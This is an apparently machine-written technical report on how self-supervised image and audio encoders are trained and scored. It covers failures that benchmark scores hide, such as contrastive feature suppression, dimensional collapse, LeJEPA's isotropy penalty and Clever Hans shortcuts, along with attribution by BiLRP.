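# Failure modes of self-supervised vision and audio models that benchmark scores do not show

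## How self-supervised models are trained and scored

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on images or sounds that nobody has labelled. The training task comes from the data itself. For example, the network may have to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, or fill in a hidden stretch of a recording. After training, engineers keep the encoder, a network that turns an image or a sound into a list of numbers called the representation. The list has 768 numbers in many mid-sized encoders and 4,096 in some very large ones. Other systems take the representation as input, such as a classifier of bird species, a speech recogniser or a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. One encoder can serve many such systems, and they inherit its errors.

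Self-supervised encoders do very well on the standard tests of object and sound recognition, but they also fail in systematic ways that the tests do not show. To see how both can be true, one has to know how the encoders are trained and what the scores measure.

Models are trained without labels mainly because labelled data is scarce and raw data is abundant. In *From Objectives to Applications*, a survey of audio methods, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that labelling heart sounds takes trained clinicians, and that finding one kind of event in hours of field recordings takes an expert. Labelled images are also much scarcer than unlabelled ones. ImageNet, the best-known labelled image collection, has about 1.28 million training images. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and automatically selected 1.689 billion of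 them to train the DINOv3 vision encoder.

Another argument for self-supervision is that it learns more general features. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) note in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* that training on labels tends to favour features that help only with those labels. Xu and colleagues go further and say that self-supervision steers models away from the accidental regularities of a labelled dataset. That is too optimistic as a general rule, because a training task made from the data can have shortcuts too.

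### Four training families

In contrastive learning, the training program makes two altered copies of each example and passes both through the encoder. It then adjusts the encoder so that the representations of the two copies move closer together and those of different examples move apart. The alterations are called augmentations, and training teaches the model to ignore them. SimCLR, a vision method from 2020, crops each photograph at random and distorts its colours. These methods use large batches because each example needs to be contrasted with many others.

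*AudioMosaic* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sound. It makes two slightly altered copies of a ten-second clip and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It cuts each spectrogram into small square patches, then removes entire stretches of time and bands of frequency, leaving about 24% of each copy for the encoder to process. Training adjusts the encoder so that its output for one copy matches its output for the other more closely than it matches its outputs for other clips in a batch of 6,144. After training, the researchers discard the small module that fed the comparison and keep the encoder.

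The choice of augmentations determines what the representation leaves out. A speech recording combines the speaker's identity, the tone of voice, the effects of the microphone and the words, and Xu and colleagues observe that it is often hard to decide which of these a model should suppress.

Self-distillation uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, instead of comparing each example with others. The student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly and is never trained directly. DINOv3 takes two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. The teacher processes the large crops, and the student learns to match the teacher's output from both the large and small crops. A crop showing only a dog's ear should therefore produce much the same output as one showing the whole dog.

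The two networks in such a scheme can match perfectly by giving the same output for every input, which makes the representation worthless. This is complete collapse; in milder forms, the representations lose variety along only some dimensions. To guard against collapse, designers add terms or modules to the training setup. DINOv3's training objective includes a term that spreads apart the representations in a batch. The audio encoder CAT, described in *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has an extra prediction module on the student's side only. CAT's teacher receives a whole spectrogram, and its student receives one with 80% hidden. The student has to predict what the teacher computed for the hidden patches, along with a summary of the whole clip.

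Masked prediction can also work without a teacher. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, splits an image into patches, hides most of them and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest. Audio-MAE does the same with spectrograms. *An overview of neural architectures for self-supervised audio representation learning* (Yadav, Theodoridis and Tan, 2025) describes how the spectrogram is cut into patches that do not overlap, 50 to 80% of them are hidden, and an encoder processes the visible ones. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the hidden patches, and training reduces the error on those patches. The decoder is usually discarded afterwards. Language models of a similar design hide only 10 to 20% of the words. Audio models hide more because neighbouring patches of a spectrogram are so similar that a model could fill small gaps without learning much.

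Several well-known speech encoders use variants of this task. HuBERT and WavLM predict which cluster of similar sounds a hidden moment belongs to, rather than the sound itself. wav2vec 2.0 combines masking with contrast and is trained to pick the true content of a hidden moment from a set of alternatives.

The boundaries between these families are loose. CAT and DINOv3 both combine self-distillation with masking, DINOv3 through a second objective for hidden patches. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) classifies the original DINO as contrastive learning and DINOv3 as masked image modelling, although DINOv3 descends directly from DINO.

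Image-text matching uses two encoders, one for pictures and one for captions. Training pulls the representation of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This is contrastive learning with a caption in place of the second crop. CLIP is the standard example, and CLAP does the same with sounds and their descriptions. The captions mostly come from the web with the pictures, so nobody has to annotate them, and some researchers therefore count these models as self-supervised. Xu and colleagues, for instance, list the matching of audio with text or video among their five kinds of audio self-supervision.

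Other papers don't count models trained on captions as self-supervised. Siméoni and colleagues call CLIP and its successors weakly supervised, and the segmentation paper lists OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP, as supervised. *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations* (2026) puts CLAP in a multimodal group, apart from the self-supervised encoders. The stricter usage is better for a study of failures because a caption reflects a person's choice of what in the picture is worth mentioning, which gives the model information that the pixels alone do not. This report therefore calls models trained on images and captions "image-text models", never "self-supervised".

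### Three ways to score an encoder

A linear probe is the commonest test. The tester freezes the encoder, computes the representation *z* of every labelled training image and fits one simple classifier on top. For each class *c* the classifier has a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and its score for that class is

*s*(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *z* + *b*(*c*).

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Because it can only compute weighted sums of the features, a good result means that flat boundaries already separate the classes in the representation.

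Nearest-neighbour classification, or k-NN, needs no training. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the procedure for ImageNet. The tester stores the representations of all 1,281,167 training images, finds the *k* most similar to a new image and has them vote on its label, with closer neighbours counting for more. With the usual setting, a neighbour at a similarity of 0.9 has about four times the vote of one at 0.8. The tester tries several values of *k* and reports the best result on the validation images. The linear probe involves a similar choice among seven learning rates. Selecting the best result in this way makes published scores slightly too high.

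In fine-tuning, the tester adds a classifier to the encoder and trains the whole network on labelled data, so the representation itself can change to suit the task. The score therefore measures how good a starting point the encoder is, not what its representation held beforehand. For BEATs, a masked-prediction encoder for audio, Huang and colleagues list a score of 38.3 on a small version of the AudioSet test after fine-tuning, but they measured 8.2 with a linear probe on its last layer. They found the more useful features in the middle layers and suspect that the last ones specialise in the pretraining task. Audio-MAE scored slightly below BEATs after fine-tuning but well above it under the probe.

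For images, Marks and colleagues compared these procedures across 26 pretrained models and eleven datasets. After they normalised the representations, k-NN and linear probing ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A linear probe on ImageNet was also the best single predictor of how models would rank on other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85. This usual score is therefore informative, at least about other classification scores. The study provides little evidence about other kinds of task, and Marks and colleagues note that some uses need a representation that ignores certain changes while others need one that keeps fine detail.

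### The standard tests

The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1,000 object classes and 50,000 validation images. With a linear probe, DINOv3 classifies 88.4% of these images correctly, the highest figure Siméoni and colleagues list for an encoder trained without labels or captions. The best image-text model in their comparison, PEcore, reached 89.3%. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports the same 89.3% as a new record, for a model trained partly on a CLIP-style collection. The leading encoders are thus within about a point of one another. One in ten of DINOv3's training batches also consisted of ImageNet images, without their labels, so the model had already trained on pictures similar to those in the test.

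AudioSet consists of roughly two million ten-second clips with labels from 527 classes of sound event. Because a clip can contain several events at once, models are scored by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the model ranks all the clips, and its average precision is higher the closer the true examples are to the top. mAP is the mean of these scores over all classes, and a perfect score is 100. ESC-50 is a much smaller test of environmental sounds in 50 classes, scored by accuracy.

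After fine-tuning, AudioMosaic reaches 50.2 mAP on the full AudioSet and 97.5% on ESC-50. CAT also reaches 50.2 mAP on AudioSet and scores 98.6% on ESC-50, but Han and colleagues trained it with extra targets from CLAP, which learns from captioned audio, so captions contributed to the result. Without the extra targets, CAT scored 49.4 mAP and 96.5%. A variant that took its targets from Audio-MAE, which trains on sound alone, scored 50.6 mAP and 98.4%. Differences this small on AudioSet mean little. Huang and colleagues consider the full AudioSet test nearly saturated for encoders that have trained on the same clips twice, first without labels and then with them.

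*MAEB* (2026) describes HEAR as one of the first attempts to test general-purpose audio representations across speech, music and environmental sound. HEAR has 19 tasks, from counting speakers to naming the strokes of an Indian drum. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the top average scores in *USAD 2.0*, with 84.4 for an encoder that learned partly from supervised models and 82.9 for one that learned only from self-supervised models.

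SUPERB tests speech encoders on 15 tasks, including recognising words, speakers and emotions, and separating two voices. The encoder stays frozen, and a separate mixture of its layers is learned for each task. The tasks use different measures, so a single top score would hide differences in performance between them. *SPEAR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) beats WavLM Large, the previous leader, on 12 of the 15. In transcribing individual speech sounds, its speech-only model has an error rate of 2.56%, compared with 3.06% for WavLM Large. SpidR 2.0, a newer encoder, has an error rate of 2.72% in *GSLM2* (2026).

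### Terms for what goes wrong

A pathology is a systematic failure that comes from how a model was trained or built. For example, bathroom scales have a pathology if they read two kilos heavy whenever they stand on carpet. Anyone who knows about the carpet can predict this error, but it does not average out over many weighings the way a scattered error of a hundred grams would.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but is not what the task is about. A pupil who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct can pass without knowing the subject. Self-supervised tasks have shortcuts too, even though they have no labels. Huang and colleagues alter both copies of a clip before hiding parts of them, because two copies with nearly identical patches would let the model match them on those patches and learn nothing else.

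Invariance means giving the same representation to inputs that differ in some respect. People do something similar when they recognise a friend's voice both on the telephone and in person. Whether invariance helps depends on the task. An encoder that is invariant to colour will recognise a tomato under lamps of any colour, but it won't help tell whether the tomato is ripe.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. It can greatly increase a model's error. Huang and colleagues cite results for a detector of machine-made environmental sounds built on wav2vec 2.0, measured by equal error rate, which is the error at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%. On fakes generated from text, the detector's rate was 0.26% when its training had covered both the source recordings and the generating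 programs, and 45.8% when both were new. Under the same change, the rate for AudioMosaic with a linear classifier rose from zero to 4.8%, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the encoder.

### What a high score leaves open

A score such as 88.4% on ImageNet shows that a simple rule can predict most labels from the representation, for images like those in the test, but it does not show which cues the rule relies on. A linear probe gives weight to any number in the representation that helps separate the classes in its training images. If most photographs of snowploughs contain snow, numbers that track white ground will work about as well as numbers that track the blade. The validation images come from the same collection and also tend to contain snow, so either kind of number raises the score.

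Encoders with similar scores on ImageNet can differ widely on images from other sources, and only testing on such images reveals the difference. In the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, probes on two self-supervised encoders, DINOv3 and Franca, score 3.6 points apart on ImageNet's validation images. The same probes score 24.5 points apart on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Franca's accuracy falls from 84.8% on ImageNet to 54.5% on ObjectNet.

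## Useful features lost in contrastive training

A classifier built on an encoder can use only the information that the representation retains. In contrastive learning, this depends on which features the encoder uses to match altered copies of the same image. One easy cue, such as colour, may be enough, so the encoder can do the task almost perfectly and still represent shape or small objects badly. Researchers call this feature suppression.

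### The contrastive loss

Most contrastive methods minimise a quantity called the InfoNCE loss. SimCLR's version appears in Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. For one image it is

*L* = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / ( exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σ exp(*s*ᵢ/*τ*) ) ].

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity between the encoder's outputs for two copies of the same image, which form a positive pair. Each *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the first copy and a copy of another image in the batch, called a negative. Σ sums the terms for all the negatives. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, each a list of numbers, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at right angles. The temperature *τ* is a constant that the researcher chooses. A low temperature magnifies differences in similarity and gives most of the weight to the negatives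 that look most like the image. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct partner, and the loss is zero when that probability is 1.

SimCLR passes the representation through a small extra network, the projector, and computes the similarities on the projector's output. Researchers discard the projector after training.

Suppose there are 255 negatives and the temperature is 0.1. If all the similarities are equal, the correct partner has a probability of 1/256 and the loss is about 5.5. If the encoder instead reaches a similarity of 0.9 for the positive pair and 0.1 for every negative, the numerator is exp(9), about 8,103, and the negatives add 255 × exp(1), about 693, to the denominator. The probability is then 0.92 and the loss about 0.08.

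If an encoder reached these similarities from colour alone, learning shape could lower its loss by at most another 0.08. The training signal would also be weaker, because the gradient that pulls a positive pair together is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct partner, a factor that has fallen from 0.996 at chance to 0.08.

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) shows this in a training run. The experimenters put a different watermark in the top left corner of each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and both copies of each picture kept its watermark. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero, whereas it fell much more slowly without the watermarks.

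### Experiments with competing features

In 2020, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that when they trained SimCLR with only one kind of augmentation, it matched pairs of augmented images almost perfectly but learned poor representations. Two random crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and the researchers showed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that the network was using the histograms, so they distorted the colours as well as cropping.

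Raising the colour distortion from one eighth of the standard setting to the full setting increased linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. This difference fits the conjecture, since a network trained on labels can't succeed just by matching colours, but it doesn't prove that histograms were the cue.

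The researchers also had to remove a shortcut that didn't depend on the content of the images. Their networks rescaled activations using averages over the images on each processor. Because both copies of an image were on the same processor, these averages leaked information about which copies belonged together. To prevent this, they computed the averages over the images on all processors.

Later in 2020, Chen, Luo and Li built datasets in which they could control the competing cues (*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*). In one, they overlaid copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph and varied the number of different digit images used across the dataset. Using more digit images made it easier to tell photographs apart by their digits. It also made linear probes on SimCLR's representations better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the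 photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on the ImageNet labels barely fell, so the objects were still recognisable under the digits.

A second dataset had two digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. When both were 20 pixels wide, a probe on SimCLR's representation recognised the fixed-size digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small digit fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit was 99.4%. Most of the drop came as the larger digit grew from 50 pixels, where accuracy on the small one was still 87.5%, to 60 pixels, where it was 24.9%. With supervised training, accuracy on the small digit stayed at 99.0%. Lowering SimCLR's temperature helped somewhat, raising accuracy on the small digit from 20.3% to 39.9% when the other was 80 pixels wide.

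SimCLR performed well on eight digits of equal size, so crowding alone was not the cause. Encoders can similarly favour people over fish in natural photographs, but using digits allowed the researchers to vary size alone.

In the third dataset, the researchers attached a random number to each image as extra channels, which the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning anything useful about the picture. Ten bits give 1,024 possible codes, so in a batch of 256 most images have a unique code, and the encoder can solve the contrastive task from the code alone. Larger batches help little, because each added bit doubles the number of codes. BYOL, which doesn't use negatives, had the same weakness in preliminary tests. These datasets are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and they don't measure how often such strong cues occur in ordinary data.

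In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Robinson, Sun and colleagues asked whether better optimisation would solve the problem. They defined an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same for every value of that feature. They proved that, for images with several independent and evenly distributed features, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses one of those features or separates its values. The proof assumes an unlimited number of negatives. An encoder can therefore lack a useful feature even when its loss cannot be reduced any further.

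A lower loss sometimes went with a worse representation. In one experiment, researchers trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. Colour is the easy feature here, in that a probe can read it well even from an untrained network.

*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found feature suppression in both SimCLR and MoCo v2, another contrastive method. On Trifeature, the encoders learned colour and texture well but not shape. The paper also reports that CLIP, an image-text model, performed poorly on a range of attributes. Controlled evidence is scarcer for audio, although *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) studies the same phenomenon in contrastive audio embeddings.

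### What cropping teaches

Augmentation is the main way to keep an encoder from relying on easy cues. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) measured which differences an encoder learns to ignore through augmentation. They looked for units in the network that respond to a class of object, and counted how often each unit still responded when the object was partly hidden, turned or lit differently. Their score averages the results for the best units for each class, and 100 is perfect.

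Compared with a network trained on ImageNet labels, MoCo v2 was better only at ignoring occlusion, scoring 84.2 against 80.9. This is expected, since crops often show only part of an object. At ignoring changes of viewpoint, MoCo v2 scored 85.2 and the supervised network 89.5. At ignoring differences between objects of one category, such as two models of car, they scored 62.5 and 66.1. PIRL, which crops more aggressively, scored only 53.0 on this last test. Cropping never shows an object from a new viewpoint, and contrastive training pushes the representations of two different cars apart even though they belong to the same category.

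Cropping can also teach an encoder to represent different objects as similar. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a sofa and the other a refrigerator, and training then makes their representations more alike. This mostly doesn't happen with ImageNet, because its pictures tend to show one object in the centre. To measure the effect, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one encoder on 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes and another on the same number of single objects cut out of such scenes.

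The encoder trained on whole scenes was worse at distinguishing isolated objects than the one trained on cut-out objects, scoring 71.9 against 75.3, but it scored higher on the standard test of whole photographs, 64.4 against 59.6. A likely reason is that some objects often appear together, so an encoder can infer one from the presence of another and do well on whole photographs without telling them apart.

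One proposed repair uses video, in which objects turn and move by themselves. The method tracks regions from frame to frame and uses two views of a region, at least 40 frames apart, as a positive pair. Compared with ordinary MoCo v2 training on frames from the same videos, it raised the viewpoint score from 81.6 to 85.0 and ImageNet accuracy from 30.3% to 36.5%. The tracking was essential, because ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.3% when whole frames were paired instead. The method requires suitable video and an extra tracking step, and its ImageNet accuracy was still slightly below the 38.5% of an encoder trained on a similar number of ImageNet pictures.

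### How representations collapse

The negatives in the contrastive loss prevent complete collapse, in which every image gets the same output, but not the milder, partial form called dimensional collapse. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*.

"Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning" measures how the outputs of a SimCLR model vary across the ImageNet validation images. The model's projector outputs 128 numbers, and their covariance matrix records how they vary together. Each singular value of this matrix gives the amount of variation along one direction, and several were practically zero.

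Their theory gives two causes. The first appears in a network with a single linear layer, *z* = *Wx*, whose weights *W* change during training according to

d*W*/d*t* = *WX*, with *X* = Σ₀ − Σ₁.

Σ₀ measures how much images differ from one another, and Σ₁ measures how much the augmentation changes an image, both weighted by the loss. Along a direction in which *X* has the value *a*, the weights grow or shrink as exp(*at*), where *t* is training time. If the augmentation changes a feature more than that feature varies between images, *a* is negative and the feature's weights shrink. With *a* = −1, they fall to 0.7% of their original size after five units of time. Strong colour distortion could remove hue from a representation in this way.

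The other cause operates even when augmentation is weak, but it requires at least two layers. During training, the directions in neighbouring layers align. The strength of a direction in one layer then grows at a rate proportional to its current strength times the square of its strength in the other layer. If each direction is equally strong in both layers, one that starts twice as strong as another grows eight times as fast, other things being equal. The weak directions fall further behind and stay close to zero. These derivations assume linear encoders, so they suggest what happens in real, nonlinear encoders but don't prove it.

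The projector protects the representation from much of this. After 100 passes through ImageNet, SimCLR reached a linear-probe accuracy of 66.5% with its usual nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 51.5% with none. Without a projector, the representation itself collapsed along many dimensions. Jing and colleagues also tried DirectCLR, a simpler method that has no projector and applies the loss to only part of the representation. It reached 62.7%, which is better than SimCLR with a linear projector but worse than with a nonlinear one. Their theory does not fully explain why the nonlinear projector works so well.

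*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a variant of SimCLR that nearly doubled the number of dominant directions on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. But more directions do not necessarily mean more useful features, since an encoder could fill all its dimensions with fine distinctions of colour. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can suppress a feature and still spread its outputs evenly over every direction, so fixing collapse does not automatically fix suppression.

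### Changing the negatives or the features

If colour is too easy a cue, one can choose negatives of the same colour, since an encoder can't tell a red car from other red cars by colour. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder in this way by sampling negatives that the encoder already embedded close to the anchor, and also by lowering the temperature. The encoder then represented shape and texture better, but colour worse. They proved that in the extreme case, where the positive pair and all the negatives share certain features, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses those features.

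They then developed implicit feature modification, which alters the encoder's outputs instead of the images. It moves the positive copy's output away from the first copy's and moves the negatives' outputs towards it. This subtracts a small amount *ε* from the similarity of the positive pair and adds *ε* to that of each negative. In the earlier example, an *ε* of 0.1 turns the similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.49, so the cues the encoder already has are no longer enough. Training uses the average of the original and altered losses, so the encoder also has a reason to keep the old cues.

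On Trifeature, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on ordinary photographs were small. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. On lung scans, a model predicting a measure of breathing capacity explained 61.5% of the variance, up from 56.6%. The method adds almost no computation, but it requires choosing *ε*, and no single value was best for every task. The value that best predicted breathing capacity lowered one measure of accuracy in grading emphysema from 81.8% to 80.6%.

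Later fixes have taken both approaches. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* describes a method from 2024 that draws an example's negatives from the example's own cluster, so that the negatives resemble it in the features already learned. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) combines supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses to diagnose a form of leukaemia from blood smears. The labels can indicate which features matter, but self-supervised learning was meant to remove the need for them.

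### Keeping what augmentation discards

Another approach keeps the augmentations but tries to retain information about what they changed. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2021), Xiao, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder that feeds several output spaces. One is invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others is invariant to all but one. A space that remains sensitive to colour, for instance, can help distinguish flowers that differ mainly in colour. The combined spaces worked better than a single invariant one on both broad and fine categories. The method needs additional altered copies of each image, and the designer still has to list in advance the changes that might matter.

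A representation is equivariant to a change if it responds to that change in a consistent way. Darkening a photograph shifts an equivariant encoder's output in much the same way for every photograph, so a later system can read off the brightness or disregard it. *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* (Yerxa, Feather and colleagues, 2024) added this requirement to standard self-supervised losses by applying the same pair of alterations to different images and training the encoder to make the resulting shifts agree. The trained models predicted the responses of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex better than models trained only for invariance. This is evidence that the representation contains the extra information, but not that the method recovers a feature that an easier cue has suppressed.

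### LeJEPA and its successors

LeJEPA does away with negatives altogether. It belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict the representation of one view of an image from that of another. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), who introduced it in *LeJEPA*, wanted to replace the many devices against collapse, such as teacher networks, with a single principle. Their loss is

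*L* = (1 − *λ*) × prediction error + *λ* × SIGReg.

The prediction error is the squared distance between each crop's representation and the average representation of the large crops. SIGReg is a penalty that pushes the representations in a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. It projects the batch onto many random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. The constant *λ*, usually 0.05, sets the balance between the prediction error and SIGReg.

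The argument for spreading representations evenly in all directions is based on linear probes. If a useful feature varies only slightly in the representation, the probe needs a large weight to use it, which the usual penalty on large weights discourages. Balestriero and LeCun proved that for any uneven distribution, there is some task on which the probe does worse than it would with an even one.

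The paper's highest reported ImageNet score is 79%. About 50 network designs trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet without collapse, and the training loss predicted accuracy well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Accuracy still depended heavily on the choice of crops. With four crops per picture, it was 53.1% with one large crop and 72.3% with two.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg can miss the collapse it is meant to prevent. They constructed batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, confined them to fewer than 64 directions, and adjusted them to make SIGReg's penalty small. SIGReg did not detect the collapse in any batch confined to 48 directions or in 90% of those confined to 32. Checking more random projections did not help. Each projection mixes many directions, so a collapsed batch looks almost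 the same in projection as one that uses all 64, and sampling noise in a small batch hides the difference. A batch of 1,024 was large enough to reveal the collapse to 48 directions.

These batches were built to pass the test, but the researchers also found that real LeJEPA representations used far fewer effective dimensions than were available. They also did not think a perfectly round cloud was desirable. The proof about probes is about the worst possible task, and real tasks are not chosen to be the worst. The prediction term also conflicts with the penalty, because it gives ambiguous images shorter representations. In a round cloud, a representation's length is unrelated to its direction.

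Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the distributions of length and direction separately and lets the two depend on each other. On ImageNet, a large encoder trained with PolarReg reached 77.2% after 100 epochs, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. After 400 epochs it reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for *VISReg* (2026), another LeJEPA variant. On a set of flower species, however, PolarReg scored 86.2% after 100 epochs, below LeJEPA's 91.2%. Unfamiliar images tend to have short representations, so length can also be used to detect them. This method detected heavy corruption almost perfectly but missed mild blur and changes of contrast, which the encoder had learned to ignore through augmentation.

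*Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) makes a theoretical objection to the Gaussian target. It describes an artificial world of 513 scenes, two of which make up half of all examples, plus random details that change from view to view. Training on prediction alone produces a representation of only the scene. With a LeJEPA-style Gaussian penalty, every optimal solution also keeps some of the random detail. This is because an encoder that represented only the scene would put half of the examples on two points, which is far from Gaussian, and including random detail smooths the distribution. The example shows that a penalty meant to preserve information can preserve the wrong information, but it doesn't show how much this affects encoders trained on photographs.

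### Does masked prediction avoid the problem?

A model that predicts hidden pixels is less able to rely on a single easy cue. Knowing the colour of a photograph helps it fill in a missing patch, but isn't enough to reconstruct the edge of a table. The random-bit experiment supports this indirectly, because the bits that ruined SimCLR barely affected a variational autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its whole input. Chen, Luo and Li saw this as a possible direction for a solution, although they did not test a masked autoencoder. Reconstruction also rules out complete collapse, since a constant output can't describe many different pictures.

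However, the features may be harder to use. The linear-probe accuracies below come from the comparison by Das and Chaudhari. B, L and H mark increasing encoder sizes.

| Encoder | Training task | Size | Epochs | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Car models | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | contrastive | B | 300 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 67.5 | 57.9 |
| DINO | self-distillation | B | 400 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 73.9 | 63.6 |
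| MAE | masked pixels | L | 1,600 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| I-JEPA | masked representations | H | 300 | 79.3 | 85.5 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| PolarReg | JEPA with penalty | L | 400 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 57.3 |

MAE has a larger encoder than MoCo v3 and trained for five times as many epochs, yet it scores lower on everything except aircraft. As with the audio encoder BEATs, the lower scores show only that a linear probe can't extract the information as easily from MAE, which may still contain it. The scores in the table are also for whole images, and patch features can lose detail even while such scores rise.

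I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning From Images With a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), predicts the representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels. It does better than MAE on ImageNet but worse on cars and aircraft, despite its size. Because the encoder no longer has to account for every pixel, dimensional collapse is possible again. In small-scale tests from *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), adding SIGReg to I-JEPA raised its effective number of dimensions from 107 to 186, so the original had left many dimensions unused.

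Models trained to predict representations can also lose features when the representation is too small to hold them all. *Predictive Closure* (2026) trained JEPAs under this limit on artificial image sequences. One feature resembled a traffic light and was itself unpredictable. The more it helped predict other features, the better a probe could read it from the representation. According to the paper's theory, a feature's value depends on which others the encoder keeps, so training that targets one feature also affects those that compete with it for space.

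## Right answers from the wrong part of the image

A classifier can give the right answer even when its encoder represents the object badly, if something else in the picture tends to appear with the object. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof and convinced some of the leading experts of the day. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered correctly only if the person watching him also knew the answer. The horse was responding to small changes in people's posture and tension as he tapped (Beran, 2012, *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*).

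*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses accurately in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, but relied mainly on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's response to a horse, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so relying on them did not lower the classifier's accuracy score.

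That classifier had learned from labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in unsupervised encoders. A flaw in an encoder can do more damage, because systems built on the encoder inherit it. The figures below come from the August 2024 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025.

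The paper calls all four encoders it examined unsupervised, but CLIP and PubMedCLIP are image-text models, and only SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned without captions. Both match two altered copies of each image, but they prevent collapse in different ways.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs of regions

An encoder on its own outputs representations and gives no answer to explain. The similarity between two images, measured by the dot product of their representations, can be explained instead. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image.

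BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which explains a single number that a network has computed. LRP works backwards from that number. At each layer, it divides a unit's share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP applies LRP to every number in both representations and combines the results:

*R*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *r*ₖ(*i*) × *r*′ₖ(*j*).

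Here *r*ₖ(*i*) is the part of the *k*th number in one image's representation that LRP assigns to region *i* of that image, and *r*′ₖ(*j*) is the corresponding part for region *j* of the other image. *R*(*i*, *j*) is the contribution of that pair of regions.

Suppose that two X-rays, A and B, each consist of a printed label and a pair of lungs, and that the encoder produces two numbers. In A, the label contributes (3, 0) and the lungs (0, 1). In B, the label contributes (2, 0) and the lungs (1, 1). Both representations are then (3, 1), and their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The formula divides it as follows:

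| | Label of B | Lungs of B |
|---|---|---|
| Label of A | 6 | 3 |
| Lungs of A | 0 | 1 |

Only a tenth of the similarity comes from comparing lungs with lungs. Eberle and colleagues proved that these contributions add up to the similarity in a common type of network without constant terms. In other networks, the sum may not be exact.

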